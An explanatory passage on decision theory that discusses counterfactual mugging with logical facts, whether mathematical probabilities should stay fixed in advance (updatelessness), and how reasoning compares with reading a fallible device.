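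This conclusion sounds absurd because it ranks a poor calculator above a proof, but it follows only if the predictor asks in every case what the student would say after proving "even", including cases where Q is odd and any such proof would contain a mistake. If the predictor instead let the student apply the better method to the actual number and passed on the result, the best policy would be to write that result, which is almost certain to be right.

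Rabin's randomised primality test raises a further difficulty. Suppose the player of the $1,000 bet plans to run it ten times on a random odd number below 2⁴⁰, and one run returns "No", which proves that the number is composite. The predictor then asks what to answer in the case where the same number passed all ten runs. If the prior probability of a prime is 0.07 and composites pass half of all runs, the probability of drawing a prime that passes all ten is 0.07, and the probability of drawing a composite that does so is about 0.0009. The best policy for that case appears to be to answer "prime", which would be right about 98.7% of the time.

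However, a prime never gets a "No", so the predictor would have to show the player a false result to find out what the player would say about a prime after a "No". If the predictor won't show false results and acts only on numbers that could have produced a "No", those numbers are all composite, and the player should say "not prime" under both analyses. The calculator case doesn't have this problem because the calculator can show "even" or "odd" for any number.

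### Does proving something differ from reading a device?

Nesov wanted to compare knowledge gained by reasoning with knowledge gained by looking at a display. We usually expect a mathematical result to hold in every case, but a reading to count only in cases where someone took it. His version with a proof suggests that reasoning has the same limits as reading a display, because anyone who proves something might have made a mistake.

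One participant went further and argued that all knowledge is like a reading. Someone who checks that 2 + 2 is even might picture two pairs of dots or go through a formal proof. Either way, they rely on their brain, an imperfect calculator. If their brain had given a different answer in another case, the participant would want the test sheet in that case to match that answer.

Nesov partly agreed, but pointed out that a person must use some method of reasoning even to think about how reliable their methods are. When the student multiplies 0.5 by 0.99 to compare policies, they do not treat the product as a display that might be wrong. They could check the product, but they would have to rely on that check without checking it too, as in Hume's regress. Nesov said he did not see how to combine the two points of view smoothly.

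The difference therefore seems to be in how the agent uses a piece of reasoning. An agent can treat any proof as a fallible output and give it an error rate, but it cannot do this for all of its reasoning at once. This also explains why a proof can deserve far more confidence than a calculator's answer without being a different kind of evidence.

### Should mathematical probabilities be fixed in advance?

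A related problem replaces the coin toss with a mathematical fact. If the millionth digit of π is even, a predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The predictor asks for the money, and the agent, who now has time to compute the digit, confirms that it is even.

Paying at this point costs $100 and gains nothing. But beforehand, an agent that gave each possibility a probability of 1/2 would have calculated the expected value of a plan to pay as 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether the agent should keep using that 1/2 for such choices after computing the digit. It makes the case for doing so with the example of an AI system that writes a program to act in its place.

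1. The program will face the predictor's offer, and the AI system will receive whatever the program wins or loses.
2. The AI system cannot compute the digit, but the program will be able to.
3. The only thing left to decide is whether the program pays when asked.
4. Deciding that it pays is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

An AI system that bets on unknown digits as it would on coin tosses will accept the offer, so it will write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even. If the system itself would refuse to pay in the program's position, then before learning the digit it would prefer to replace itself with a different program. To avoid this, it seems to need to base its choices on a fixed prior over mathematical claims, even after it proves some of them true or false.

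An agent that keeps its original probabilities should still use its calculations. In the prime-number bet, the player's payoff doesn't depend on what it would have done with a different result, so the best policy by the original probabilities is to run the test and use the answer. Keeping those probabilities changes the choice only when the payoff in one case depends on what the agent would do in another.

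### The case against fixed probabilities

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* itself describes the conclusion as startling. An agent with a fixed prior would have to keep giving up money for the sake of cases in which, say, 2 + 2 is 5. A long reply in its discussion explains why this might be worse than paying after an ordinary coin toss. An agent that sees a coin land tails learns which of several possible cases it is in, and heads remains a real possibility for its policy to take into account. Computing a digit instead shows the agent which cases were possible at all. The reply's writer admits to having no general rule for weighing the agent's earlier and later views, but leans towards not paying.

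Another objection in the same discussion is that the offer may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but a correct verification would have shown that it was odd. This problem doesn't arise with a coin, because the predictor can show the agent the other side. *counterfactuals thick and thin* makes a similar point, that we can use a causal model of the world to determine which claim about what would have happened is correct, but we have nothing like that for logical facts.

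Suppose someone asks what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. A person who multiplies digit by digit would get 38, but one who works in binary would never use 3 × 3 and would still get 39. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that a predictor who changes one mathematical fact must also change the facts connected to it, then the facts connected to those, until the change spreads to all of mathematics. The predictor could change only the most obvious uses of the fact, but the predictor would then decide which uses count as obvious.

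One proposed solution is to compare proof lengths. The predictor should assume that the agent would pay when "if the digit is even, the agent pays" has a shorter proof than "if the digit is even, the agent does not pay". But both statements follow from any proof that the digit is odd. The rule is therefore useful only if that proof is longer than a direct proof of what the agent would do, and it is hard to see why the agent's reward should depend on which proof is longer.

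Some agents would pay without caring about impossible cases. Suppose the predictor tests the agent by simulating it with a falsified calculation. An agent whose calculation shows "even" may be the real agent, with a correct result, or the simulated one, with a false result. If both are equally likely, paying is again worth $4,950 on average. This agent pays because it doubts its own calculation, just as it might doubt a reading from a screen. The argument works only if the predictor falsifies every method the agent could use to check the digit.

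Fixed probabilities also make an agent easy to exploit. A predictor that looked up the digits of π and asked only about even ones would collect $100 every time. The agent can protect itself by insisting on a coin toss to decide whether an even or an odd digit triggers the request for money, because knowing π then gives the predictor no advantage.

One compromise is for the agent to update its probabilities when it computes something but keep to its original policy when it makes ordinary observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. If it expects an offer that depends on an unknown digit, it can still commit to paying, or write a program that will pay, before it computes the digit. Critics reply that bargaining between agents may create many such situations, some before an agent has had a chance to commit.

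An agent that fixes its probabilities in advance must also decide how long to compute first. If it stops too early, it may be stuck with poor estimates. For example, an agent that had only tried dividing 91 by 2, 3 and 5 when it fixed its probabilities could keep making sacrifices for the case where 91 is prime, even after factorising it. An agent that computes for too long will already know the digit when it chooses its policy, and will turn down an offer it would earlier have wanted to accept.
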